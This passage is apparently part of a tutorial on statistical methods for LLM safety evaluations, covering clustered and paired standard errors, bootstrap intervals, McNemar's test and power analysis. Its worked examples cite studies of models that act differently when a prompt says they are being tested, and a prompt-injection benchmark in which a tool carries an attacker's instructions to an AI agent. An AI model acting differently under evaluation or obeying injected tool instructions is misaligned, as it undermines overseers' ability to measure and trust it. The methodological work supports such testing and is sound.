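The table compares the methods for the four invented prompts and for the earlier example of 100 prompts with 10 runs each, a 10% unsafe rate and ρ = 0.6. Standard errors are in percentage points. The formulas and the last column leave out the factor (n − 1)/n, which matters only when there are few prompts.

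| What the computer redraws | Variance it estimates | Four prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual runs | (between + within)/(nK) | 11.2 | 0.95 |
| Whole prompts with all their runs | (between + within/K)/n | 20.6 | 2.40 |
| Prompts, with one run of each | (between + within)/n | 25.0 | 3.00 |
| Prompts, then runs within them | (between + within × (2K − 1)/K²)/n | 21.6 | 2.47 |

Double counting inflates the standard error only slightly when ρ is high, because most of the variance then lies between prompts. At ρ = 0.1 with five runs per prompt, it would make the standard error 23% too large. Zhou and colleagues resampled programming problems and then runs, and got an interval 2.05 times as wide as the pooled one. The design effect implied 1.99, while the two-stage formula gives 2.04, so double counting may explain the small difference.

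If a claim covers only the prompts in the test, the evaluator should keep every prompt and resample only the runs within each one. With K runs per prompt, the variance from this method is (K − 1)/K of what it should be, which is half when K is 2. Multiplying it by K/(K − 1) corrects this.

### When the bootstrap is worth using

Many evaluators bootstrap the standard error of an ordinary average, and Miller cites OpenAI's evaluation software as an example. Miller calls this "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used", since the usual formula works for any large set of independent questions. In the invented example, resampling prompts gave the same standard error as the clustered formula, which supports this view. The bootstrap is more useful for a statistic that takes several steps to calculate.

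The time horizon is one such statistic. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the research organisation METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define it as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They ran each model about eight times on each of 170 tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve of the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time and found where the curve crosses 50%. They then fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, for models released between 2019 and 2025, and found that the horizon doubled about every 207 days.

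No simple formula gives the uncertainty of the doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated, so they used a bootstrap. It has three levels because some tasks belong to families of related tasks. They redrew the data 10,000 times, each time selecting task families, then tasks within those families, and then runs of those tasks. The resulting 95% interval is 166 to 240 days.

This method also adds noise at the lower levels, where the data already contain it. With eight runs per task, it counts the noise from the runs about 1.9 times, and it also counts variation between tasks in the same family more than once. The derivation above is for averages, so it applies only roughly here, but it suggests that METR's intervals are a little too wide. Pooling all the runs would have caused a much larger problem.

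The uncertainties in different models' horizons are related. If a redraw contains easy tasks, every model's horizon gets longer and the slope of the trend changes little. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. To compare sources of error, they also resampled tasks, runs and models separately and recalculated when the trend would reach tasks that take a person a month.

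### How firm a ranking is

A ranking of models may depend on which prompts the test happened to include. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, used the cluster bootstrap to check a ranking of eight open models from his own study. The models listed the parts of each prompt, such as rules and conditions. Each model's score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely its lists agreed when it received the same prompt again. The study did not concern safety, but the method would work equally well for a ranking by unsafe rate.

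For each redraw, Sarkar selected one set of prompts, scored all eight models on it, and sorted them again. A difficult prompt can lower several models' scores together, so if each model had its own redraw, differences in the prompts would look like differences between the models.

The ranking was stable only at the bottom. GPT-OSS 120B stayed last in 99% of bootstrap resamples, and the model above it kept its place in 86%. The middle four models kept their places in 27% to 48% of resamples, and the top two in 68% each. The results therefore show which model was least consistent, but not which was most consistent. Sarkar warns that these percentages are not probabilities that a rank is correct. The measure is also strict, because a model that moves by one place counts as having lost its rank.

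Models had between 3 and 22 prompts each, and the top model, MiniMax M2.1, had only three. Its score was 0.96, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.00. It scored 1 on two of its prompts, so its score on the third must have been about 0.89. The lower end of the interval is therefore its score on its worst prompt. No redraw of these three prompts can produce a lower average, although a fourth prompt could easily have done so. Sarkar had to discard 417 of the 10,000 redraws because they contained none of this model's prompts.

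The bootstrap also leaves out uncertainty from choices made in the analysis. Sarkar measured some prompts in more than one round of testing. Using the earliest results instead of those from the round with the larger time budget changed the scores of four of the eight models and lowered the share of prompts with perfect agreement by 7.1 percentage points. Resampling prompts from either set of results would not have revealed this difference.

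### Too few prompts

With few prompts, bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow. The bootstrap resamples only the prompts in the test, so rare kinds of prompt that the test missed never appear. The percentile interval also doesn't account for the error in estimating the spread from few prompts, whereas the t-test does so by using a higher threshold.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true score, and checked how often each type of interval contained that score. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies treating the average of many independent values as roughly bell-shaped. Intervals from the bootstrap and from the usual standard error both missed the true score too often. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval from the standard error contained it only 92.5% of the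 time.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in correlated groups, which have the same structure as runs of a prompt. Clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model gave intervals that contained the true score as often as they should. That comparison favours the Bayesian model, because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed. When they changed those distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than CLT-based intervals and often did better.

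Arawjo reached a similar conclusion from simulations for the evalstats package and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. Most versions of the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. A version that adds a little random noise to each redraw gave wide enough intervals for graded scores, but they became too wide as the number of items grew. For a single model, evalstats uses the Wilson interval for scores of 0 or 1 and a "logit-t" interval, which applies the t-test to log-odds, for graded scores. Averages of repeated runs are fractions, so the logit-t interval seems the natural choice for them. The package also has intervals designed for repeated runs, but Arawjo has not yet published a validation of them.

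Resampling can also be unreliable when there are many prompts but few groups of them. Kassis planned to resample whole subject areas in a set of science benchmarks but considered this unstable with fewer than eight areas, and resampled individual questions in those cases. This makes the interval steadier but ignores any correlation within a subject. Grouping does not always widen the interval. On a medical benchmark, the drop in accuracy was significant when Kassis resampled body systems but not when he resampled questions.

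#### A study with 20 items

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) report that the bootstrap changed one p-value from 0.025 to 0.18. They tested whether a model behaves differently when a prompt describes the request as part of a safety evaluation. They presented 20 requests as an evaluation, as a message from a real user or without any context. The models included OLMo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Each request had two wordings, and they ran every combination of wording and context seven times on each model, which gave 84 responses per request for these two models together.

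Burnat and Davidson tested whether that training had changed the effect of the evaluation label on harmful answers. A logistic regression with standard errors clustered by request gave p = 0.025. They then resampled the 20 requests 1,000 times, keeping all 84 responses to each request, and repeated the regression on each resample. For each one, they divided the difference between its estimate and the original estimate by its standard error. The bootstrap p-value was 0.18, the share of resamples in which this ratio was at least as large as the original estimate divided by its standard error. Both analyses treated the request as the independent unit, so pseudo-replication does not explain the difference between the two p-values.

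Burnat and Davidson attribute the higher p-value, 0.18, to redraws with very few harmful answers, in which the regression produces unstable standard errors. They excluded 26 redraws in which the regression failed completely. The estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of redraws. They therefore regard 0.18 as an artefact of applying this kind of bootstrap to rare events and keep 0.025 as their main result. For refusals, which were much more common, the two methods nearly agreed, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.062.

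Burnat and Davidson's explanation is plausible, but it does not make 0.025 reliable. The trained model gave 48 harmful answers, 29 of them to one request, and a redraw of the 20 requests leaves that request out 36% of the time. The result is unstable partly because it rests on so few requests. The authors acknowledge that clustered standard errors are also unreliable with 20 clusters, so their main tests of each model use one average per request. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent in these data, but its significance depends on the method. They describe the study as a pilot and plan a larger one with 480 requests.

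### When no prompt fails

If a model gives no unsafe answers, the bootstrap is as uninformative as the usual standard error. Every redraw has an unsafe rate of zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

When a model passes every prompt, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the probability that it passes all n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p for which this probability is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A model that passes 100 out of 100 prompts could still fail on up to about 3% of similar ones.

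Several methods also work when some prompts fail. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every true failure rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or more, and at least a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or fewer. The Wilson interval uses a similar test, but with the bell-curve approximation and a standard error calculated from each candidate rate. A simple Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than necessary.

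The table shows 95% limits for 100 prompts with one run each.

| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap over prompts | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3% |
| Rule of three | up to 3.0% | does not apply |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.18% to 5.4% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.24% to 5.4% |

The rule of three gives a smaller upper limit than the others because it puts the whole 5% error on one side. The last column shows that the bootstrap is still too optimistic when one prompt fails.

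All of these formulas need one result of 0 or 1 per prompt, so if 100 prompts are run five times each with no failures, the sample size is still 100. This gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, which is somewhat cautious. Counting all 500 runs would give 0.6%, which is usually too low.

The beta-binomial model gives limits between these two. With its parameters a and b from the previous section, the probability that a prompt passes all K runs is the product of (b + j)/(a + b + j) for j from 0 to K − 1. Setting the probability that all 100 prompts pass all five runs to 5% gives an upper limit on the average failure rate of about 2.1% at ρ = 0.8 and 0.7% at ρ = 0.1. A test without failures provides no information about ρ, so the evaluator must get its value elsewhere. Since a model that rarely fails may have a very different ρ from the models in published studies, the limit based on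 prompts alone is safer to report.

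## Comparing two models on the same prompts

Evaluators often run a safety benchmark to check whether a new version of a model is less safe than the old one. If the two versions answer different prompts, the new one may look worse only because its prompts were harder. If both answer the same prompts, a hard prompt raises both unsafe rates, so subtracting one rate from the other removes most of its effect.

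### The paired procedure

1. Run both models K times on every prompt, with the same settings and the same judge.
2. Average each model's runs of each prompt, as for a single model.
3. For each prompt, subtract the old model's average from the new model's. This gives n paired differences.
4. Average the differences, and calculate the standard error and the interval from them in the same way as from one model's prompt averages.

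Individual runs normally don't need to be matched, because one model's third run has no special connection with the other model's third run. The table repeats the four prompts from the first section and adds invented results for a new model.

| Prompt | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% | +40 |
| B | 20% | 0% | −20 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| D | 80% | 100% | +20 |
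| Average | 50% | 60% | +10 |

The standard error of the average difference is 12.9 points. It would be 34.2 points if the models had produced the same rates on two separate sets of prompts. Pairing reduces the standard error because both models do badly on prompts C and D and fairly well on A and B. With only four prompts, the 95% interval for the difference still runs from −31 to +51 points.

### The variance of a paired difference

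Let ω² be the variance, across prompts, of the true difference between the two models' rates. The observed difference on a prompt also contains noise from each model's runs. Miller shows that these contributions add up:

variance of the average difference = (ω² + within_A/K + within_B/K)/n

where within_A and within_B are the two models' within-prompt variances. The first term can be written as

ω² = between_A + between_B − 2 × covariance of the two models' rates

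If the two models have equal between-prompt variances, ω² becomes 2 × between × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between their per-prompt rates. ω² is therefore smaller when the same prompts tend to be hard for both models.

Miller illustrates the gain with two models whose rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with r = 0.5 and no noise from runs. He says that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but this appears to be a slip. The covariance is 1/24, and subtracting twice that from 1/6 leaves 1/12, so pairing cuts the variance by half.

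Whether more runs can help depends on ω², the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models' failure rates. If a new version fails one percentage point more often on every prompt, ω² is zero, and enough runs will make the standard error as small as the evaluator likes. Now suppose an update makes the model always answer a kind of request it used to always refuse, and changes nothing else. If these requests make up 10% of the prompts, ω² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each of them gives the same result on every run, so only more prompts can make the estimate more precise.

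Readers can calculate the paired standard error without the individual scores if they know each model's standard error and the correlation between the two models' prompt averages. Without that correlation, they have to treat the results as unpaired, so Miller recommends publishing it whenever a report compares models.

### Two opposite errors in the pooled test

The two-proportion test, the textbook test for comparing two percentages, treats all nK scores of each model as independent. When the scores come from repeated runs of shared prompts, the test counts K runs of a prompt as K separate prompts, which makes the standard error too small. It also counts variation in prompt difficulty that affects both models as noise, which makes the standard error too large.

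The algebra is short if both models have the same between-prompt and within-prompt variances:

pooled variance = 2 × (between + within)/(nK)

true variance = 2 × (between × (1 − r) + within/K)/n

Dividing the true variance by the pooled one gives

K(1 − r)ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1 + ρ × (K(1 − r) − 1)

The pooled test is overconfident only if this ratio exceeds 1, which requires K(1 − r) > 1, and it is too cautious if the ratio is below 1. The two errors cancel at two runs per prompt when r = 0.5 and at ten when r = 0.9. The intra-cluster correlation ρ does not affect where the errors cancel, but it determines how wrong the test is on either side of that point. If r = 0, the ratio is the ordinary design effect. If the variances are unequal, the pooled test is overconfident when Kω² exceeds between_A + between_B.

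The next table shows how often a nominal 5% pooled test would find a difference between two equally safe models, using ρ = 0.6 as in the earlier illustrations.

| Runs per prompt | False positives at r = 0.5 | False positives at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 16% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 29% | 5% |
| 20 | 44% | 12% |

A false-positive rate far below 5% is also a problem, because such a test can miss real changes, including a decline in safety. With 100 prompts, one run each, a 10% unsafe rate and r = 0.9, an observed difference must reach 8.3 points to be significant in the pooled test, but only 5.6 in the paired test. This is also why the ordinary design effect can correct a comparison between models in the wrong direction, as *Who Gets Named* warned.

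An evaluator could estimate r and adjust the pooled test, but this would require the same per-prompt scores as the paired test, which needs no adjustment.

The same problem arises in medical trials in which each hospital gives one treatment for a period and then switches to the other. Hospitals correspond to prompts, patients to runs and treatments to models. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη for such trials, where m is the number of patients per hospital and period, ρ is the correlation between patients in the same hospital and period, and η is the correlation between patients in the same hospital but different periods. With m = K and η = rρ, this is the ratio derived above.

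Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, explain that grouping patients by hospital reduces precision and that switching each hospital between treatments recovers some of it. Switching has no advantage if η, the correlation between the outcomes of patients at the same hospital in different periods, is zero. They cite a 2015 review which found that only 10% of analyses of such trials had accounted properly for both the grouping and the switching.

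### Why repeated runs matter more in a comparison

For a single model, extra runs often add little precision because most of the variance lies between prompts. Pairing removes much of that variance, so run-to-run noise makes up a larger share of the rest. With 100 prompts, a 10% unsafe rate, ρ = 0.6 and r = 0.9, going from one run to five lowers the standard error of one model's average by 18%, from 3.0 to 2.5 points. The same change lowers the standard error of the paired difference by 45%, from 2.9 to 1.6 points.

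Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise using millions of scored answers to individual questions from many benchmarks. Wang compared every model with every other on the same questions, which gave more than 100,000 pairs, and estimated ω² for each pair along with the noise from repeated answers and the sum of the two. The noise from repeated answers was usually larger than the variation between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to repeated answers.

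Wang shows what this means for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Observed difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, runs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, runs averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

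Pairing and averaging work much better together than either does alone. The last column refers to observed differences, and about half of all tests would miss a true difference of exactly that size.

In a second example, Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, to compare two training runs that started from the same model. One was ahead throughout training, but an unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. A paired analysis with one answer per task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. These versions are slightly different models, so the result describes a stretch of training rather than a single model. Averaging helped so much because the standard error due to tasks was only about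 a sixth of that due to repeated answers.

A graph of such scores during training can still mislead, because every point comes from the same tasks. The standard deviation of a benchmark's average score across several repeats can mislead for the same reason. It reflects only the noise between runs, and it is imprecise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that an estimate based on the five averages had about 500 times the variance of one based on the scores for each question.

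#### Whether this holds for safety scores

All of Wang's data come from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect. In a comparison of two models with equal variances and one run per prompt, the noise from runs exceeds the variation between prompts when

within > between × (1 − r), or r > 2 − 1/ρ

The rough estimates of ρ from Larsen's refusal tests were 0.80 to 0.86 with partial answers counted as unsafe, so r would have to exceed about 0.75 to 0.84. With partial answers counted as safe, the estimates were 0.65 to 0.75, and r would have to exceed about 0.46 to 0.67. Two successive versions of a model could easily agree that closely, but models from different developers may not, because developers can have different rules about what to refuse.

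Wang suggests that models do similarly on each question because they learn from similar data by similar methods. This explanation is less convincing for refusals, which depend partly on each developer's policy. The main source of variation in scores also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variation came from repeated answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, although the total was about the same.

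Wang also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that with one run per question the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the textbook standard error of one model's score. If the two models' scores have equal variances, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − rρ) times that of one model's score, so the rule holds when rρ is about 0.5. For two versions of a model with ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the rule overstates the standard error by about a third.

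An evaluator can check these conditions with a pilot. The estimate of ω² is the sample variance of the paired differences minus (within_A + within_B)/K. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per question, omitting this kind of correction gave an error of about 70% in the variance between questions, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The estimate of r is the covariance of the two models' prompt averages divided by the square root of between_A × between_B, which is about 0.93 for the four invented prompts.

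### McNemar's test

If each model answers each prompt once, evaluators often use McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the new model is unsafe, and c the number on which only the old one is. Prompts with the same verdict from both models do not enter the test. If the models are equally safe, each remaining prompt is as likely to fall in one group as in the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

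z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, only the new model fails on 14 and only the old one fails on 5. McNemar's test gives z = 9/√19 = 2.06 and p = 0.039. The exact version, which treats the 19 prompts as fair coin tosses, gives p = 0.064. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, its false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7% at a nominal 5%. They prefer the simple z formula or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail. Here the mid-p value is 0.041.

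*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether models refuse differently when a prompt tells them they are being tested. The study used 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, each in English and five Indian languages. Each test compares two cues within one model and one language, so each original prompt contributes one pair. For analyses across languages, the study uses a regression that groups all responses to the same original prompt.

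#### Why McNemar's test needs one score per prompt

An evaluator with ten runs per prompt might pair the two models' runs in order and enter all the pairs in McNemar's test. This accounts for the pairing but is still pseudo-replication, because the ten pairs from one prompt share that prompt's true difference. The test therefore underestimates the standard error whenever ω² is above zero. With ρ = 0.6, r = 0.9 and ten runs, the standard error would be too small by a factor of about 1.5, and 18% of tests on equally safe models would give a false positive.

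*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* deals with the same difficulty in a medical survey. Patients and their relatives answered the same questions, and each patient–relative pair contributed several answers. The study therefore used an adjusted McNemar test by Durkalski and colleagues. Let D be the difference between two models' averages on a prompt. With equal numbers of runs, the adjusted statistic is

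(sum of all D)²/(sum of all D²)

With one run per prompt, D is −1, 0 or 1, and this statistic is the square of McNemar's z. With several runs, it is nearly the square of the paired t-statistic. The only difference is that it measures the spread of the differences around zero instead of their average. An evaluator who has several runs per prompt can therefore use the paired procedure.

Keeping only one run per prompt also makes McNemar's test valid, but it loses the precision that the other runs would add.

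Pairing cannot make up for a lack of prompts. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) used McNemar's test to compare ways of choosing video frames for a model, with one answer to each of 900 questions. A small difference found on the full set changed direction in 35.8% of random 200-question subsets.

### A test with planted effects

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measured how much a comparison can lose by using single runs. They used Agent Security Bench, which has 400 cases that are equivalent to prompts here. In each case, an AI agent has a task to complete, and one of its available tools carries an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent uses that tool.

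Bounite and Iklassov ran the models at temperature zero on a deterministic server, so exact repeats gave identical results. The order in which the agent saw its tools still affected the results, although it had nothing to do with the agent's security. They therefore ran each agent 12 times, randomly reshuffling the tools for each case in every run. For Llama 3.1 8B, two runs disagreed on 13.6% of the cases on average.

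They then created artificial defences of known strength. In each of 2,000 trials, they divided an agent's 12 runs at random into two groups of six and changed a random set of successful attacks to failures in every run of one group. They compared McNemar's test on one run from each group with a randomization test on all 12 runs. The randomization test calculates the difference between the two groups' average attack success rates, recalculates it for all 924 ways of dividing the runs into two groups of six, and counts how often the recalculated difference is at least as large as the original.

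The table shows the percentage of trials in which each test detected the planted effect.

| Agent | 2 points, six runs per group | 2 points, one run | 3 points, six runs per group | 3 points, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5 | 12.8 | 100 | 29.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 100 | 24.4 | 100 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100 | 39.4 | 100 | 74.9 |

Without a planted effect, the randomization test reported a difference in 3.0% to 4.5% of trials and McNemar's test in 0% to 5.4%. Bounite and Iklassov warn that these figures "do not estimate a test's level", meaning its true false-positive rate, because all the trials for an agent reuse the same 12 runs and so are not independent experiments. For the same reason, they say the detection rates only illustrate the tests' power.

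The comparison also favours the randomization test because that test uses six times as many runs and treats the 400 cases as fixed, reshuffling runs without drawing new cases. A paired test that treats the cases as a sample would probably detect the planted effects less often, though it should still gain from averaging six runs.

The experiment also shows how separate prompts can become dependent. The original software used one random seed to set the tool order in every case. Across seven agents, the variance of the attack success rate between seeds was on average 1.7 times what independent cases would produce. When each case was shuffled separately, which was measured on three of the agents, the ratio was 0.9. If a setting affects all prompts in a run, even an analysis that correctly groups results by prompt can therefore understate the uncertainty. The evaluator can avoid this by varying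 the setting separately for each prompt.

Bounite and Iklassov also tested a real defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. With single runs of Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under another. In a test planned in advance, they used eight new sets of shuffles of the tool order and ran the agent with and without the defence under each. Here the runs had to be matched because both runs in a pair had the same tool order. The attack success rate was lower with the defence in all eight pairs, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016 after correction for two tests).

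## How many prompts and runs a small safety change requires

In Bounite and Iklassov's experiment, single runs often missed a planted change of two or three points. Before running a test, an evaluator can estimate this risk with a power analysis, which relates the probability of detecting a change to its size, the number of prompts and the number of runs per prompt.

### The sample-size formula

The evaluator first chooses three numbers. The significance level α is the accepted rate of false positives, usually 5%. The accepted probability of missing a real change is β, usually 20%, which gives a power of 80%. The third number, δ, is the size of the change the test should detect.

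At the 5% level, an increase is significant when the observed average paired difference exceeds 1.96 times its standard error (SE). If the true difference is δ, the observed difference exceeds δ − 0.84 × SE in 80% of tests. The test therefore has 80% power when δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE, which gives δ = 2.80 × SE.

Miller combines this condition with the variance of a paired difference from the previous section. Here z_α/2 is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84, and the formula gives the number of prompts:

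n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + within_A/K + within_B/K)/δ²

As before, ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the two models' rates. If the number of prompts is already fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((ω² + within_A/K + within_B/K)/n)

Because δ is squared in the first formula, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many prompts.

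In Miller's first example, the scores contain no noise from runs and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The second example has 198 questions and a within-prompt variance of 1/6 for each model. Running each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

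Both examples use 1/9, which appeared to be a slip in the previous section. With 1/12, the first example needs 727 questions, and the detectable difference in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The advice to have 1,000 questions also depends on there being no run noise. If the models in the first example had the second example's within-prompt variance and answered each question once, detecting a 3-point difference would take more than 3,600 questions.

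### A one-point change in safety

Safety evaluators often look for smaller changes at lower failure rates. Suppose both versions of a model give unsafe answers in about 5% of runs, with ρ = 0.6 and r = 0.9. The variance of a single score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, of which 0.0285 lies between prompts and 0.019 within them. So ω² is 2 × 0.0285 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0057, and the two within-prompt variances add up to 0.038.

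The table shows how many prompts a paired test needs to detect a change of one percentage point with 80% power. The last two columns show what a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, could do.

| Runs per prompt | Prompts needed for 1 point | Runs per model | Detectable change with 520 prompts | Power for 1 point with 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,430 | 3,430 | 2.6 points | 19% |
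| 5 | 1,044 | 5,220 | 1.4 points | 51% |
| 20 | 597 | 11,940 | 1.1 points | 74% |
| Unlimited | 447 | – | 0.9 points | 86% |

At least about 447 prompts are needed, however many times each is run, because more runs do not reduce ω². The new version may be safer on some kinds of request and less safe on others, and a different set of prompts would contain a different mix of them. Even with unlimited runs, a test with 520 prompts cannot detect a change smaller than 0.9 points with 80% power.

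The floor disappears if the claim is only about those 520 prompts. The variance is then 0.038/(nK), so the smallest detectable change falls to 1.1 points with five runs per prompt and 0.5 points with twenty.

The results are sensitive to r. If r were 0.5 instead of 0.9, ω² would be five times as large, and detecting one point would take at least 2,237 prompts, however many times each was run. If ρ were 0.8, which is closer to the estimates from Larsen's refusal tests, a test with one run per prompt would need 2,088 prompts instead of 3,430, but the minimum with any number of runs would rise from 447 to 597.

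The number of prompts needed also depends on how the change is distributed across requests. If the one-point rise comes entirely from 1% of requests that the model used to always refuse and now always answers, ω² is 0.0099, and detecting the change takes at least 777 prompts. An evaluator worried about a change concentrated in a few requests should therefore plan with a larger ω² than one estimated by comparing two harmless versions of a model.

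A pilot can supply the variances if the evaluator subtracts the run noise from the observed variance of the differences, as described earlier. When prompts come in groups, Miller recommends drawing whole groups for the pilot and gives versions of the variances that include the correlations within each group. If the differences within groups of ten had a correlation of 0.1, the required number of prompts would rise from the 1,044 in the table to about 1,980.

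### Choosing the number of runs under a budget

The best number of runs depends on what a new prompt costs compared with a run. Let c be the cost of writing and checking one prompt, d the cost of running it once on both models and judging the answers, and W the sum of the two within-prompt variances. For a given precision, the number of prompts must be proportional to ω² + W/K, and each prompt costs c + dK. The total cost is therefore proportional to

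(ω² + W/K) × (c + dK) = ω²c + Wd + ω²dK + Wc/K

Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal. Solving ω²dK = Wc/K gives

cheapest K = √((c/d) × (W/ω²))

In the illustration, W/ω² is 0.038/0.0057, or about 6.7. If each prompt costs $5 and each run on both models costs 5 cents, the cost ratio is 100 and the cheapest K is about 26 runs per prompt. Detecting a one-point change then costs about $3,500, compared with $17,300 with one run per prompt, $5,500 with five and $4,800 with a hundred. The cost changes little near the minimum, and 20 runs would cost about 1% more than 26.

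Tests of AI agents can have a much lower cost ratio, because each run may involve many steps. If a task costs $10 to write and $2 to run on both models, the cheapest K is about 6. If suitable prompts already exist and cost nothing, the formula gives zero. Each prompt needs at least one run, so the best design is to run as many prompts as possible once each. Extra runs become useful once the evaluator has used every prompt.

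The same reasoning applies to a single model's unsafe rate, with the ratio of within-prompt to between-prompt variance replacing W/ω². At ρ = 0.6 this ratio is only 0.67, so with a cost ratio of 100 the cheapest K is about 8. More repetition is worthwhile in comparisons than in single estimates because pairing removes much of the variance between prompts. Larsen's advice to use at least three runs is about finding the right label for each prompt, which is a separate problem.

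The old and new versions of the model do not need the same number of runs. If an earlier test ran the old version 20 times per prompt with the same settings and judge, the evaluator can reuse those scores. In the illustration, the evaluator would then need 820 prompts instead of 1,044, with five runs of the new version on each.

### A plan that counts runs

Suppose an evaluator plans the same test with the textbook formula for comparing two percentages, which treats every score as independent. The formula gives a requirement of 2 × 0.0475 × 7.85/0.01², or about 7,457 scores per model. The evaluator has 373 prompts for each model and runs each one 20 times, which produces 7,460 scores per model and appears to meet the requirement.

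If each model is tested on its own set of 373 prompts, the true standard error of the difference is 1.26 points, and the smallest change the test can detect with 80% power is about 3.5 points. A correct analysis would detect a one-point change only about 12% of the time. If the evaluator also pools the runs in the analysis, a significant result is poor evidence of a real change, because with 20 runs per prompt and ρ = 0.6, about 58% of such tests would show a significant difference between equally safe models.

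Using the same 373 prompts for both models lowers the detectable change to about 1.3 points. This is close to the target only because r is 0.9 in this example; at r = 0.5, the detectable change would be 2.5 points. With separate prompt sets, the evaluator would need about 4,620 prompts per model, each run 20 times, to detect a one-point change.

### Detecting a change and bounding a rate

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Kaur uses power analysis to check whether each of eight public test sets could show that a model's harm rate had halved. The analysis assumes independent prompts, one score per prompt and no pairing.

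Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test, or 3,679 in a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. Kaur then simulated 8,000 one-sided tests for each prompt set. The tests detected the improvement in 22.6% of simulations with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% with HarmBench's 400. Even with the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, they detected it in only 59.3%. A two-sided test on AdvBench would have roughly 15% power.

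These figures depend on the harm rate, which Kaur assumed because published estimates are scarce. At a rate of 8%, four of the eight sets had adequate power. Detecting a halving of the harm rate takes about 47/p prompts, where p is the original rate, so rarer harms need proportionally more prompts. The sets also measure different things. XSTest, for example, contributes 250 harmless prompts and measures how often a model refuses them.

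Testing both models on the same prompts could lower the requirement considerably. If ρ is 0.6 for each model and r is 0.9, the paired formula gives about 2,290 prompts with one run each and 800 with five. But if 1% of prompts always fail and an update fixes half of them, detecting the improvement takes about 1,560 prompts regardless of the number of runs. These figures are approximate. A test with 800 prompts would contain only a few that fail often, so simulating the planned test is more reliable than using the formula.

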